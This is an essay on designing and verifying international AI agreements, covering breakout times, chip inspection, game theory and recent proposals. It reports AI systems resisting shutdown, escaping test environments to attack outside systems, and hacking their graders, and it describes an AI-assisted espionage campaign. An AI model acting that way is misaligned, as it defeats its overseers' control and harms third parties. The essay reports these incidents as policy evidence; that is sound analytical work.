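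Faster detection costs more. With Gan's assumed costs and benefits, monitoring is worthwhile for both sides until about month 19. That limit comes earlier, at about month 11, if governments need two months to restart their own programmes, and later, at about month 32, if the cost of monitoring is halved. If the follower had as many chips as the leader, it could catch up in only 4.4 months from the start, and the agreement would never be worthwhile at the original cost. All these dates depend on invented payoffs, but shorter catch-up times would make monitoring harder to justify regardless of the exact values. Combining a pause with a cap on chips could help, because the catch-up time in this model would stop shrinking if the stock of chips stopped growing.

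However, catching up with the leader may not be decisive. In the same example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader resumes after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced level first. The follower gains only if it can use its temporary lead, for instance to sabotage its rival. Drafters of an agreement against racing would have to decide what size and duration of lead they want to prevent.

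Countries outside the agreement also limit how long a pause can last. Scher and colleagues think if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the rules elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

### Where the comparison with uranium fails

The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and that amount barely changes over decades. Nobody knows the equivalent amount of computation for AI. If a dangerous model needs somewhere between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, 10,000 chips would take between 23 days and more than six years to train it. Negotiators would therefore do better to compare agreement designs over the whole range, since giving a single breakout time would imply more precision than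 anyone has.

The dangerous amount of computing also shrinks as methods improve. If an agreement starts with a breakout time of a year, nearly all of it spent on computing, and methods become six times more efficient over the next year, the breakout time would fall to about two months. To keep it at a year, the parties would have to cut the number of unmonitored chips to a sixth every year, or slow the research that improves the methods.

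A state can also divide the work among many small sites. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method that needs about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth to train one model across distant data centres. Splitting a run this way may slow it somewhat, which lengthens the breakout time, but it probably lengthens the detection time by more.

A party that breaks the agreement may be able to start from an existing model. Ten thousand chips could give that model another 10^23 FLOP of training in under six hours, while a new 10^26 FLOP run would take them 231 days. Uranium offers a partial parallel, since enriching it to 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. But a state can give up that head start by shipping the uranium abroad, whereas a hidden copy of a model's weights may always remain.

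Existing models can also help with the research itself. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that if AI systems can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even with little compute. Countries might then have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones, and verifying this would be difficult. This is a strong reason to begin an agreement early, because the more capable the models that exist at signing, the shorter the breakout time, whatever happens to the chips afterwards.

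### What existing proposals expect from covert projects

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to estimate how far a secret project would get. It describes what the group thinks governments should do and is not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, let AI advance under joint supervision, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. Owners move their chips into data centres that both countries audit.

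Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records lead to many of the rest. China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage if it hid the other 1.5% and used them to train the most dangerous AI it could.

The scenario's supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese effort that begins diverting chips a year before the deal. In *Additional Research for Plan A*, a reader quotes the supplement's estimate that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which does not account for the chance that someone finds the project later.

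That many chips could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 37 hours, according to the formula. The AI Futures Project's decade is more than 2,000 times as long because it is the time a secret project would need to go from the models of 2029 to AI that gives its owner a decisive advantage. That would take years of experiments as well as a final training run, so C has to include a whole research programme.

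A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, writing on behalf of the modellers, estimates a chance of around 10% that a covert project reaches top-expert level undetected before 2040. The project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. It would also struggle to use the best legal models for its research, because inspectors would monitor their use.

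The 10% figure depends heavily on methods improving gradually. Another commenter asks what would happen if the secret project found a much more efficient, brain-like design. The reply is that such jumps have been rare at compute levels far below the frontier. That is a fair account of the past, but the project could learn from top-expert AI if its spies obtained it. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. It also expects such projects to be much more worrying if the deal starts after AI has begun to speed up AI research.

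A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objects that a 10% chance of success would not deter China, because slowing the United States could be a goal in itself. This explains why China might sign, but it explains cheating less well, because China would get the same American slowdown by complying, without the risk of exposure.

MIRI's proposal is stricter about hidden chips but relies on the same combination of searching and enforcement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that leaving AI chips in existence makes breakout time too short, but they are optimistic that strong verification, backed by governments willing to act, would stop a rogue state in time. They give no figure for how long detection would take.

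### When a state breaks out openly

The Plan A modellers estimate a roughly 50% chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades before 2040, five times the chance of a successful covert project. History partly supports this worry. Astral Codex Ten points out that START and its successor lasted a few decades, while the Iran deal lasted barely two years. If a state openly expels the inspectors, everyone knows immediately, so the detection time is zero and only the response time matters.

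Breakout time differs greatly between designs. The next table compares four designs for a state that owns 2 million H100-equivalents and wants to perform 10^26 FLOP. The first two set-up times are assumptions, the third is the construction record mentioned above, and the fourth is Scher and colleagues' estimate.

| Design | Set-up time | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Chips stay in monitored data centres with fast links | 1 week | About 8 days |
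| Chips stay, with only slow links between small groups | 2 months | About 2 months |
| Chips go into storage and the data centres come down | 4 months or more | 4 months or more |
| States destroy the chips and the industry that makes them | A decade or more | A decade or more |

The computing itself takes little more than a day in the first two designs. Halving the state's stock of chips would add about another day, whereas cutting the fast links adds weeks. Lengthening the set-up is therefore a better defence against an open breakout by a large power than reducing the number of chips. If the other parties need a month to respond, only the second of these two designs gives them enough time.

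Set-up time counts toward breakout time only if the state cannot finish preparing while the agreement is still in force. Many treaties let a party withdraw after a notice period, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that this period should give the remaining parties enough time to stay ahead of the one that leaves. A four-month notice period would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 treaties that earlier researchers examined. A fixed end date creates a similar problem, since developers who expect the agreement to lapse can use its last months to prepare.

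Plan A does badly on breakout time because it lets the stock of chips grow. In the scenario, there are about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and roughly half are used for AI research. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI takeoff, calls such a stock "dry tinder", because companies could quickly redirect it to AI research if the rules broke down. The AI Futures Project answers partly with a plan for mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side could destroy the other's data centres. Plan A also scales up compute deliberately, because chips in audited data centres, unlike better algorithms, could not leak to a covert project, so the legal projects would keep their advantage.

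A large stock of chips may be less alarming when the aim is to limit a race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much the first state to defect would increase its chance of winning the race. By that standard, an agreement between two rivals with chips ready to use could be fairly stable even though each can break out in a week, because the other can restart just as quickly. But if the aim is to prevent loss of control, a rival that restarts in response only adds a second dangerous project.

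Some readers of Plan A would rather dismantle the supply chain. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement guesses that rebuilding it and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to revive a failed agreement. The commenter also thinks espionage would find a covert project more than 70% of the time, and points out that most of its hidden chips may wear out after about five years if the project cannot replace them.

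The scenario's reply is that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make hidden chips more valuable. A covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little in a world full of legal data centres, but if those were dismantled, it might be the only advanced AI project left. Over a decade, it could make its methods 10 or 100 times as efficient. At ten times the efficiency, its 23-day run would take about 56 hours, while everyone else would still need years to rebuild their factories.

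## Settling conflicts between the aims

A rule that reduces one danger can make another worse. Dismantling the chip industry, for example, would slow an open breakout but make every hidden chip more valuable. Milder rules cause the same problem, but negotiators can usually find a compromise if they know what they are giving up.

### Training limits free chips for other work

A ban on large training runs lets companies keep their chips. Scher and colleagues intend this, because they want people to keep using today's AI applications. Suppose a company owns a million H100-equivalents and has been using 600,000 of them for training and research. After a ban it would probably use most of those to serve customers or rent them out, and prices would fall. The earlier estimate for the British network test was 56 chip-hours per attack. At that rate, 600,000 chips could run about 257,000 attacks a day.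 Safeguards would block many attacks attempted on hosted models, but none that use open models on rented chips.

The ban also leaves the balance of power unchanged, since the country with more chips can still run more copies of the best permitted model.

Training limits delay new models that would help attackers, so they conflict most with preventing misuse when existing models are already dangerous. The parties could put the freed chips into monitored storage, but at the $3 an hour assumed earlier, 600,000 idle chips would cost their owner about $16 billion a year in lost rent. A cheaper compromise is to combine the training limit with a cap on new chips, so that companies meet growing demand with the chips they already have. Cloud companies would also have to check who rents large numbers of chips. Ordinary users would be worse off later, once the freed chips were all in use and companies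 could not buy enough new ones.

### Large sites are easier to inspect and to attack

Inspectors would prefer to have all the chips at a few sites. A country with 2 million H100-equivalents could keep them at 200 sites of 10,000 each or at 20 sites of 100,000 each. If every site needs ten resident inspectors, 200 sites would take 2,000 inspectors, while 20 sites would take 200.

But a rival could destroy half the country's chips by bombing only ten of the 20 large sites, compared with 100 of the smaller ones, and could find the addresses in the agreement's register. If the government hid some of its chips in response, a rule meant to prevent loss of control would have made it harder to limit a race.

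Large sites also concentrate power within a country. A leader who seized 20 buildings would control nearly all of the country's AI and could use it to watch opponents or replace officials who refused orders. Foreign inspectors might report no violation, since every chip would still be at its declared site.

Medium-sized sites are one compromise. Fifty sites of 40,000 chips would each be large enough for satellites to find, and if one were destroyed or seized, the country would lose only 2% of its chips. The parties could also require that several companies own the sites and that no single official can change what the chips are doing. Putting some sites in third countries would protect against both a domestic takeover and a rival's attack, but the host could seize the chips. All these arrangements need more inspectors than 20 sites would.

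### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Inspectors who come to check one thing may also learn about other things. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their weapons. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the inspecting state gains a dangerous military advantage. When no level of openness meets both requirements, the states cannot make a deal, even if both would be better off with one.

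Coe and Vaynman's model shows how much detection a deal needs. Leaving out the discount they apply to future payoffs, a state has no reason to cheat secretly if

R × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λG − k

R is what the state would lose if the deal ended, λ is the chance that its secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other party detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is the gain from success and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected penalty, because the other party ends the deal when it detects the attempt or when the new weapon appears.

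With the invented values R = 1, G = 4, k = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, inspectors need at least a 28% chance of detecting an attempt in each period. If better training methods double λ, the chance of quick success, to 0.2, inspectors need at least a 69% chance. A chip inventory may be enough to reach 28%, but reaching 69% may require inspectors to read code, which the host may refuse to allow.

If inspections revealed nothing of military value, the two states in the model could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, by increasing access until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Coe and Vaynman conclude that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain the lack of arms control. The obstacle is that the inspections needed to prevent cheating can endanger the inspected state.

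Iraq is the clearest example of how inspections can conflict with a government's security. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the war in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, but the great powers still limited battleships, which their spies could count without entering a shipyard.

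How severe the trade-off is depends on what inspectors check. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing uranium and plutonium for bombs with a ban on turning them into weapons. Producing the material takes a few large plants, but a state could assemble a weapon at any of many military bases, and inspectors would need access to all of them. Counting AI chips is like verifying the production ban, because an inspector can read serial numbers in a civilian data centre without seeing any code. Identifying a workload is more like looking for weapons assembly, because it may reveal training methods, customers' data or military projects.

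The trade-off is therefore mildest for an agreement against racing, and harsher for one against loss of control or misuse. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) are more pessimistic in *Dual Use Deception*. They studied 24 military technologies and asked how easily an observer can tell each one's military uses from its civilian uses, and how widely armies and economies use it. States failed to control almost every technology that was widely used and whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, including drones, cyber weapons and weapons in space. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it.

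Their argument is strongest against limits on military AI, where inspectors would have to distinguish military systems from civilian ones. A limit on all AI chips would not require that distinction.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states in the dead zone regulate behaviour instead of capability. For example, states might ban cyberattacks on hospitals without limiting the models that could carry them out. Vaynman and Volpe admit that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be acceptable for many kinds of misuse, but it would be a poor way to prevent an irreversible loss of control.

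Past treaties reduced the danger of inspection in other ways. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited where inspectors could go and for how long. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range missiles and ended its inspections after a set period, after which the two sides relied on their intelligence services. Limits on place and time could work for AI data centres too. Ending inspections would be riskier, because an operator can run a forbidden job on the same chips the day after the inspectors leave.

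A technical alternative is to build the checks into the hardware. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, describe a secure processor that would monitor the data entering and leaving a chip and immediately block forbidden computations, without having to report what the chip was doing. They would also like to use zero-knowledge proofs, which can show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but these still need too much computing for most AI work. Until such devices exist, negotiators can reduce the risk to secrets only by accepting weaker evidence.

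### Checks on users

Checking who uses a model and what they ask it to do protects against misuse but invades the privacy of everyone else. Suppose a service has 100 million users and 1,000 of them are planning serious harm. A monitor that flags 90% of the planners and only 0.1% of other users would flag about 900 planners and 100,000 innocent people. Investigators would have to check more than a hundred accounts, on average, to find one planner.

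Many citizens would object to that, especially where the government might use the same records to find its critics. An authoritarian government might welcome the rule for this reason and describe its surveillance of dissidents as treaty compliance.

States may also refuse such checks to protect their own spies. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) recounts that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work by itself, against about 30 targets, and that roughly four of the intrusions succeeded. A government that benefits from such campaigns won't want foreign companies to identify its operators, whatever it thinks about identifying criminals.

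Negotiators can narrow the identity checks. Most people don't need a model that will attack computer networks, so companies could block such requests from ordinary accounts and ask for proof of identity only from security firms that need that capability. If 10,000 firms applied, investigators would check 10,000 customers instead of 100 million.

Checks against biological weapons can take place outside AI. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that Washington and Beijing might start by agreeing to screen synthetic DNA. DNA suppliers would check the sequences people order without seeing their conversations with AI. This would also catch some attackers who use open models, but it would do nothing about cyberattacks.

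### Export controls and China's reasons to sign

American controls on chip exports slow China's AI development and protect the American lead. They also give China less reason to join an agreement, because it would still face the controls after accepting limits on its AI.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants both export controls and an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposes that AI companies slow down and that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes this as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

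The reasoning goes back at least to a 2025 ChinaTalk interview with Dario Amodei. He said that if the United States is two years ahead of China, it could spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe, whereas if the two countries are level, each has to fear both the other's unsafe systems and being dominated by the other. He acknowledged a tension between staying ahead and developing AI carefully, but argued that export controls ease it because they extend the lead without making American companies go faster.

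China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, saw a contradiction in Amodei accepting the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting Chinese open-source models because it competes with them. The ministry wrongly treated an executive's essay as American policy, but Xiang's objection would apply equally to a government that adopted the plan.

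The size of the lead that controls can protect is uncertain. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms, counting what those firms rent abroad.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser: China rents through large American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
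| Strict: strong enforcement and no H200 exports | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls have a large effect if Chinese chipmaking stays weak and a much smaller one if it grows quickly. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, and other opponents of tighter controls argue that such controls would speed up China's own production. If they are right, the 17-fold lead is less likely than the table suggests.

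Coe and Vaynman's formula shows why export controls could either help or harm an agreement. In the earlier example, inspectors needed a 28% chance of detecting an attempt. If the controls stay in place whatever China does, China gains less from the deal and so has less to lose by breaking it. Halving R raises the necessary chance of detection to 67%. But the controls may also slow a secret Chinese programme. If they halve λ to 0.05 as well, the necessary chance falls to 26%, slightly below the original 28%.

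The best settlement would keep the second effect and avoid the first. The United States could keep its controls at the start and relax them in stages as inspectors confirmed each Chinese declaration. China would then have something to lose if it cheated. Salib's proposal to threaten tighter controls also works only if China can avoid them by complying. The United States would give up part of its lead, and China would have to disclose its chips before getting full relief.

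Sharing benefits is another possibility. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest that states could receive subsidised access to advanced models in return for not developing their own. Smaller countries might accept this, but China probably would not, since it would then depend on American companies.

Renting chips to Chinese firms is a compromise between selling them the hardware and refusing to. American cloud companies would know which firms were using the chips, but the Chinese government would be unlikely to treat rented chips as a substitute for its own, because the US government could cut off access.

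### The game theory of restraint

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Whether it is rational depends on how dangerous each government thinks a race would be.

Suppose winning a race is worth 1.5 to a state, losing costs it 1 and a catastrophe costs it 10. If both states race, each is equally likely to win. If both hold back, each gets 0. The chance of catastrophe is the same whether one state races or both do. The expected payoffs to one state are then:

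| Chance of catastrophe | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.39 | 0.15 | −1.09 |
| 5% | 0.93 | −0.26 | −1.45 |
| 20% | −0.80 | −1.80 | −2.80 |

At a 1% risk, both states would rather race than accept mutual restraint, and inspection will not change that. Game theorists call this a deadlock. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, makes the same point about very low risks when the benefit of winning is greater than the harm of losing.

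At 5%, both would prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each would do better still by racing while the other holds back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. An agreement can work here if inspectors are likely to catch cheating and the penalty is large enough.

At 20%, even racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, so each state will hold back if it trusts the other to do so. Babic and Wong (2026) think competition over AI has this structure, and compare it to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a rabbit alone. A state with the payoffs in the table should hold back if it is at least 56% confident that its rival will too. Inspections can provide that confidence, so Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, can argue for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes between states that distrust each other.

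With these payoffs, the deadlock ends at a risk of about 2.4% and the stag hunt begins at about 13%. Martin and Kelly's conclusion therefore holds if both governments take the danger seriously enough, but fails if either considers it negligible. A government that fears losing but doubts that AI could escape human control might still accept limits on chips but see little point in admitting inspectors to training runs.

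Analysts also disagree about whether a close race helps. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because it preserves the existing balance of power. Amodei prefers a lead because it gives the leader time to be careful. A lead does give the United States more room to slow down alone, but both countries have more reason to slow down together when the race is close. A bigger lead therefore may not always help negotiators who want an agreement.

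### The case that China would sign and cheat

Dodge and Hochberg reject AI arms control altogether. They argue that China favours it because Beijing intends to cheat, while American law would force American companies to comply. They cite Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations during the Cold War as precedents. They also argue that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down. They want the United States to deny China chips, factory equipment, software and cloud access, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, likewise prefer American leadership to more treaties.

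Dodge and Hochberg think inspection is almost hopeless because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no change an inspector could see. This is a good objection to verifying use from outside, but a weaker one to counting chips, which doesn't depend on what a model is writing. They also say inspectors could not check or limit computing time, but power meters and job registers can at least narrow down how much computing a declared site has done.

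A policy of unilateral denial needs much of the same chip tracking as an agreement. Its supporters report that Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and that at least 11 Chinese organisations sought such chips through cloud services. If smugglers and cloud customers can get around export controls this easily, unilateral denial also requires better information about where chips are.

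Going as fast as possible also does nothing to prevent loss of control, a danger that Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge. They cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. It still sabotaged the script in seven runs when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

Their best argument is that governments may not act on the violations inspectors find. Other governments knew that Germany was breaking the Versailles Treaty and did not stop it. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which also published Dodge and Hochberg's article, contends that the US government usually avoids acting on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If that is right, better detection alone achieves little.

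Negotiators could respond by writing consequences into the agreement. For example, if inspectors could not account for a set number of chips within 60 days, the other side could automatically resume forbidden training. The threat would be more credible because no president would have to choose between confronting China and saving the agreement. However, a clerical error could restart the race, so the parties would need a quick way to correct mistakes. In an agreement meant to prevent loss of control, resuming training would only add to the danger, so losing access to foreign chips would be a safer penalty.

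### Separate agreements, tiers or a sequence

States could deal with each aim in a separate agreement. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies combines many measures in one text, but its drafters expect states to spread them over several treaties. China and the United States might agree on safeguards against biological weapons even if they could not agree on chip limits. A publication from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly proposes to "decouple the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities".

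A separate agreement is easier to reach for DNA screening than for training limits, because the chips that make a dangerous training run possible are also a source of national power. With separate agreements, states lose the chance to trade a concession on one aim for a concession on another. Separate agreements can also leave gaps, for instance if chip inspectors are not allowed to share their findings with training-run inspectors.

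A single tiered agreement would avoid some of these gaps. Every large data centre might have to register its chips, sites capable of a large training run would also have to let inspectors check workloads, and companies with the most capable models would face further tests before release. Treaties have combined aims before, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how the Nixon administration did so in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

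Tiers make the agreement more complicated, and a dispute about one part may bring down the rest. Suppose an agreement has three parts, each with an independent 80% chance of surviving for a decade. If the failure of any part ends the whole agreement, the agreement has a 51% chance of surviving. With three separate agreements, there is a 99% chance that at least one survives. Linking the parts could still be worthwhile if states cheated less because they had more to lose.

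Lamberth and Scharre find in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that countries at war have generally complied better with simple bans than with rules that have exceptions. The complicated nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow had the advantage that they needed only two parties and limited weapons in peacetime. A tiered AI agreement would therefore be most likely to succeed if China and the United States negotiated it first and other countries joined later.

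The third option is to begin with the easiest measures. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* argues that states almost always start with narrow, practical steps, as they did in civil aviation and nuclear safety, and suggests reporting AI incidents within about 72 hours. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy proposes starting with information about risks, without expecting agreement at first. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the United States and China share ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, but warns that some tests could also help developers build those abilities.

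The United States and China have made a start. Xi Jinping discussed AI at the White House in September 2026, a visit that Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) takes as its starting point. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged both sides to use their September talks to discuss slowing frontier development. Amodei has also welcomed American steps towards an incident hotline with China. Further progress may be slow because, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither country has yet built mature institutions for governing frontier AI as a national security matter.

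Early success can make later agreements easier. Lamberth and Scharre think the campaign against landmines probably made the ban on cluster munitions possible. But negotiating agreements one after another takes time, and AI developers will not wait. At the sixfold yearly rate of algorithmic progress, two years of talks about hotlines would use up a 36-fold safety margin. The easiest measures may also have little to do with the most serious danger.

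A register of chips should be among the first steps, even though it is harder to agree on than a hotline. All three aims depend on it to some degree, and it gets harder to compile as owners resell chips and records disappear. The register would not commit either side to a limit, so the United States and China could accept it before agreeing on a fair ratio or ceiling.

### Signs that the agreement favours the wrong aim

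Any arrangement the parties choose may turn out to protect them mainly from a danger they care less about. The usual sign is that inspectors keep reporting compliance while the harm the parties care more about gets worse.

| What happens while inspectors report compliance | Aim the agreement has neglected |
|---|---|
| Victims report more successful attacks by people using permitted models | Misuse |
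| Legally trained models evade monitoring or attack systems outside their tasks | Loss of control |
| Both sides buy chips up to every limit and prepare to leave | Racing |

Each sign needs a baseline from before the agreement. Reported attacks might increase because more people use AI or because victims have become better at reporting them. If attacks double while use also doubles, the safeguards may be working as well as before. The parties should probably move inspectors from data centres to checking models before release if attacks double and most of the new ones use open models.

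A government's complaints can also show which aim matters most to it. If its officials mostly object that the other side has too many chips, a new rule about jailbreaks won't keep it in the agreement. The parties could schedule a review after 12 months and agree beforehand which results would make them change the rules. Otherwise, each side is likely to blame the agreement's problems on the aim it never wanted.

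## Checking whether a proposal verifies what it is meant to prevent

In the autumn of 2026 governments and companies announced several arrangements for slowing or supervising AI, and researchers proposed more. Most of them involve audits, monitoring or verification of some kind, but those words don't guarantee that anyone checks the stage where the danger arises. Five questions make this easier to judge:

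1. What harm does the proposal name?
2. At which stage of AI development does someone check?
3. Who does the checking, and who learns the result?
4. Which path to the harm stays open if everyone passes the checks?
5. What event would show that the arrangement had failed?

Every proposal leaves some path open, so a gap alone is no reason to reject one. A gap is serious if the open path is the most likely route to the harm. It is also a warning sign if a proposal doesn't answer the last question, because its supporters can then explain away any incident.

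Past incidents make good test cases for a proposal. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together in July 2026 to break out of a sealed test environment. They took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face. Amodei adds that the agents tried to hack into the program that graded their work.

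OpenAI had not released these models, so a proposal that names loss of control but requires tests only before public release would have missed them. A rule that applied before "deployment" would have covered them only if its drafters counted internal use as deployment.

The rise in attacks using cheap open models, which Britain's cyber agency described in November, is a suitable test case for misuse. For racing, it is enough to ask whether a state could double its stock of chips and still pass every check.

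### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay names three harms: loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He thinks commercial competition makes them worse. He argues for acting now because AI has improved much faster since the summer, as it increasingly helps to build its successors, and because the July incident showed how a group of agents can misbehave. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

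His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to that of its own staff. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models both during and after training.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
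- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as possible.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.

Embedded evaluators are well suited to checking for loss of control. They can see unreleased models and, if they have staff-like access, hear employees' concerns, neither of which power meters can detect. They would have been well placed to notice the July incident. However, Amodei's list only gives them duties to check, report and help assess, so if they found a dangerous training run, someone else would have to stop it.

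They would also help prevent some misuse, because they could check a company's safeguards and its security against theft. They could do nothing about the open models behind many of the autumn's cyberattacks, or about a company that did not let them in.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Amodei, called for slower progress. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit the leader. Amodei's answer is that governments should require every frontier company to give evaluators the same access. That would remove the suspicion that companies use evaluators as advertising, provided the companies could not choose evaluators they expected to be lenient or dismiss strict ones.

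The plan has much less detail on how states would check each other. Wagman objects that evaluators inside a company solve the problem only within that company, and the US government still doesn't know what China is doing. Amodei acknowledges in the third step that verifying compliance is hard, but he doesn't specify whether states should check chips, training runs or something else. The plan's checks are therefore weakest between rival states, which trust each other least, even though it attributes the danger partly to competition.

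In his November essay, Amodei turns the plan into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also control the pace of frontier AI development and set speed limits to stop full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human help. Amodei still rejects a complete halt because he considers it infeasible and fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

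The speed limits would be the hardest part to verify. Neither a chip count nor the FLOP total of a training run shows how much of a company's research is done by AI. Evaluators could find out from the company's records, for example by counting the experiments that AI systems designed and ran without a person choosing them. The speed limits could therefore bind a foreign rival only if that rival admitted evaluators too.

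Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to make their models safer. This suggests an agreement may be failing if evaluators learn about a serious incident from the news, or if companies slow down for a year but understand their models no better at the end of it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general and ordered federal agencies to do the same, so the accord covers today's frontier models and is not a ban on systems smarter than humans.

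Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that companies should establish:

| Layer | Who does the checking | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company | What models can do and how they behave, during training and deployment |
| Internal review | A separate team in the company | Whether the controls work and staff fix the problems they find |
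| External review | An independent auditor or evaluator | Whether the controls work |
| Board oversight | A committee of independent directors | Reports from the other layers, and whether the company acts on them |

The risks it names include cyber, biological and chemical threats. Under one clause, companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into technical systems in unintended ways. The clause followed incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models got out of their test environments.

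The accord covers the right stages for loss of control, since its checks begin during training. The July incident would have fallen within its scope. Its weakness is that the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. This helps directors who want to fix a problem, but a rival government learns nothing from it. The accord also creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

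An episode from the same day shows why this matters. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the company already had the information, and a second internal team might have given the same warning and been dismissed too. The board committee is the layer that could have helped, but only if the warning reached it and the directors were willing to overrule the executives.

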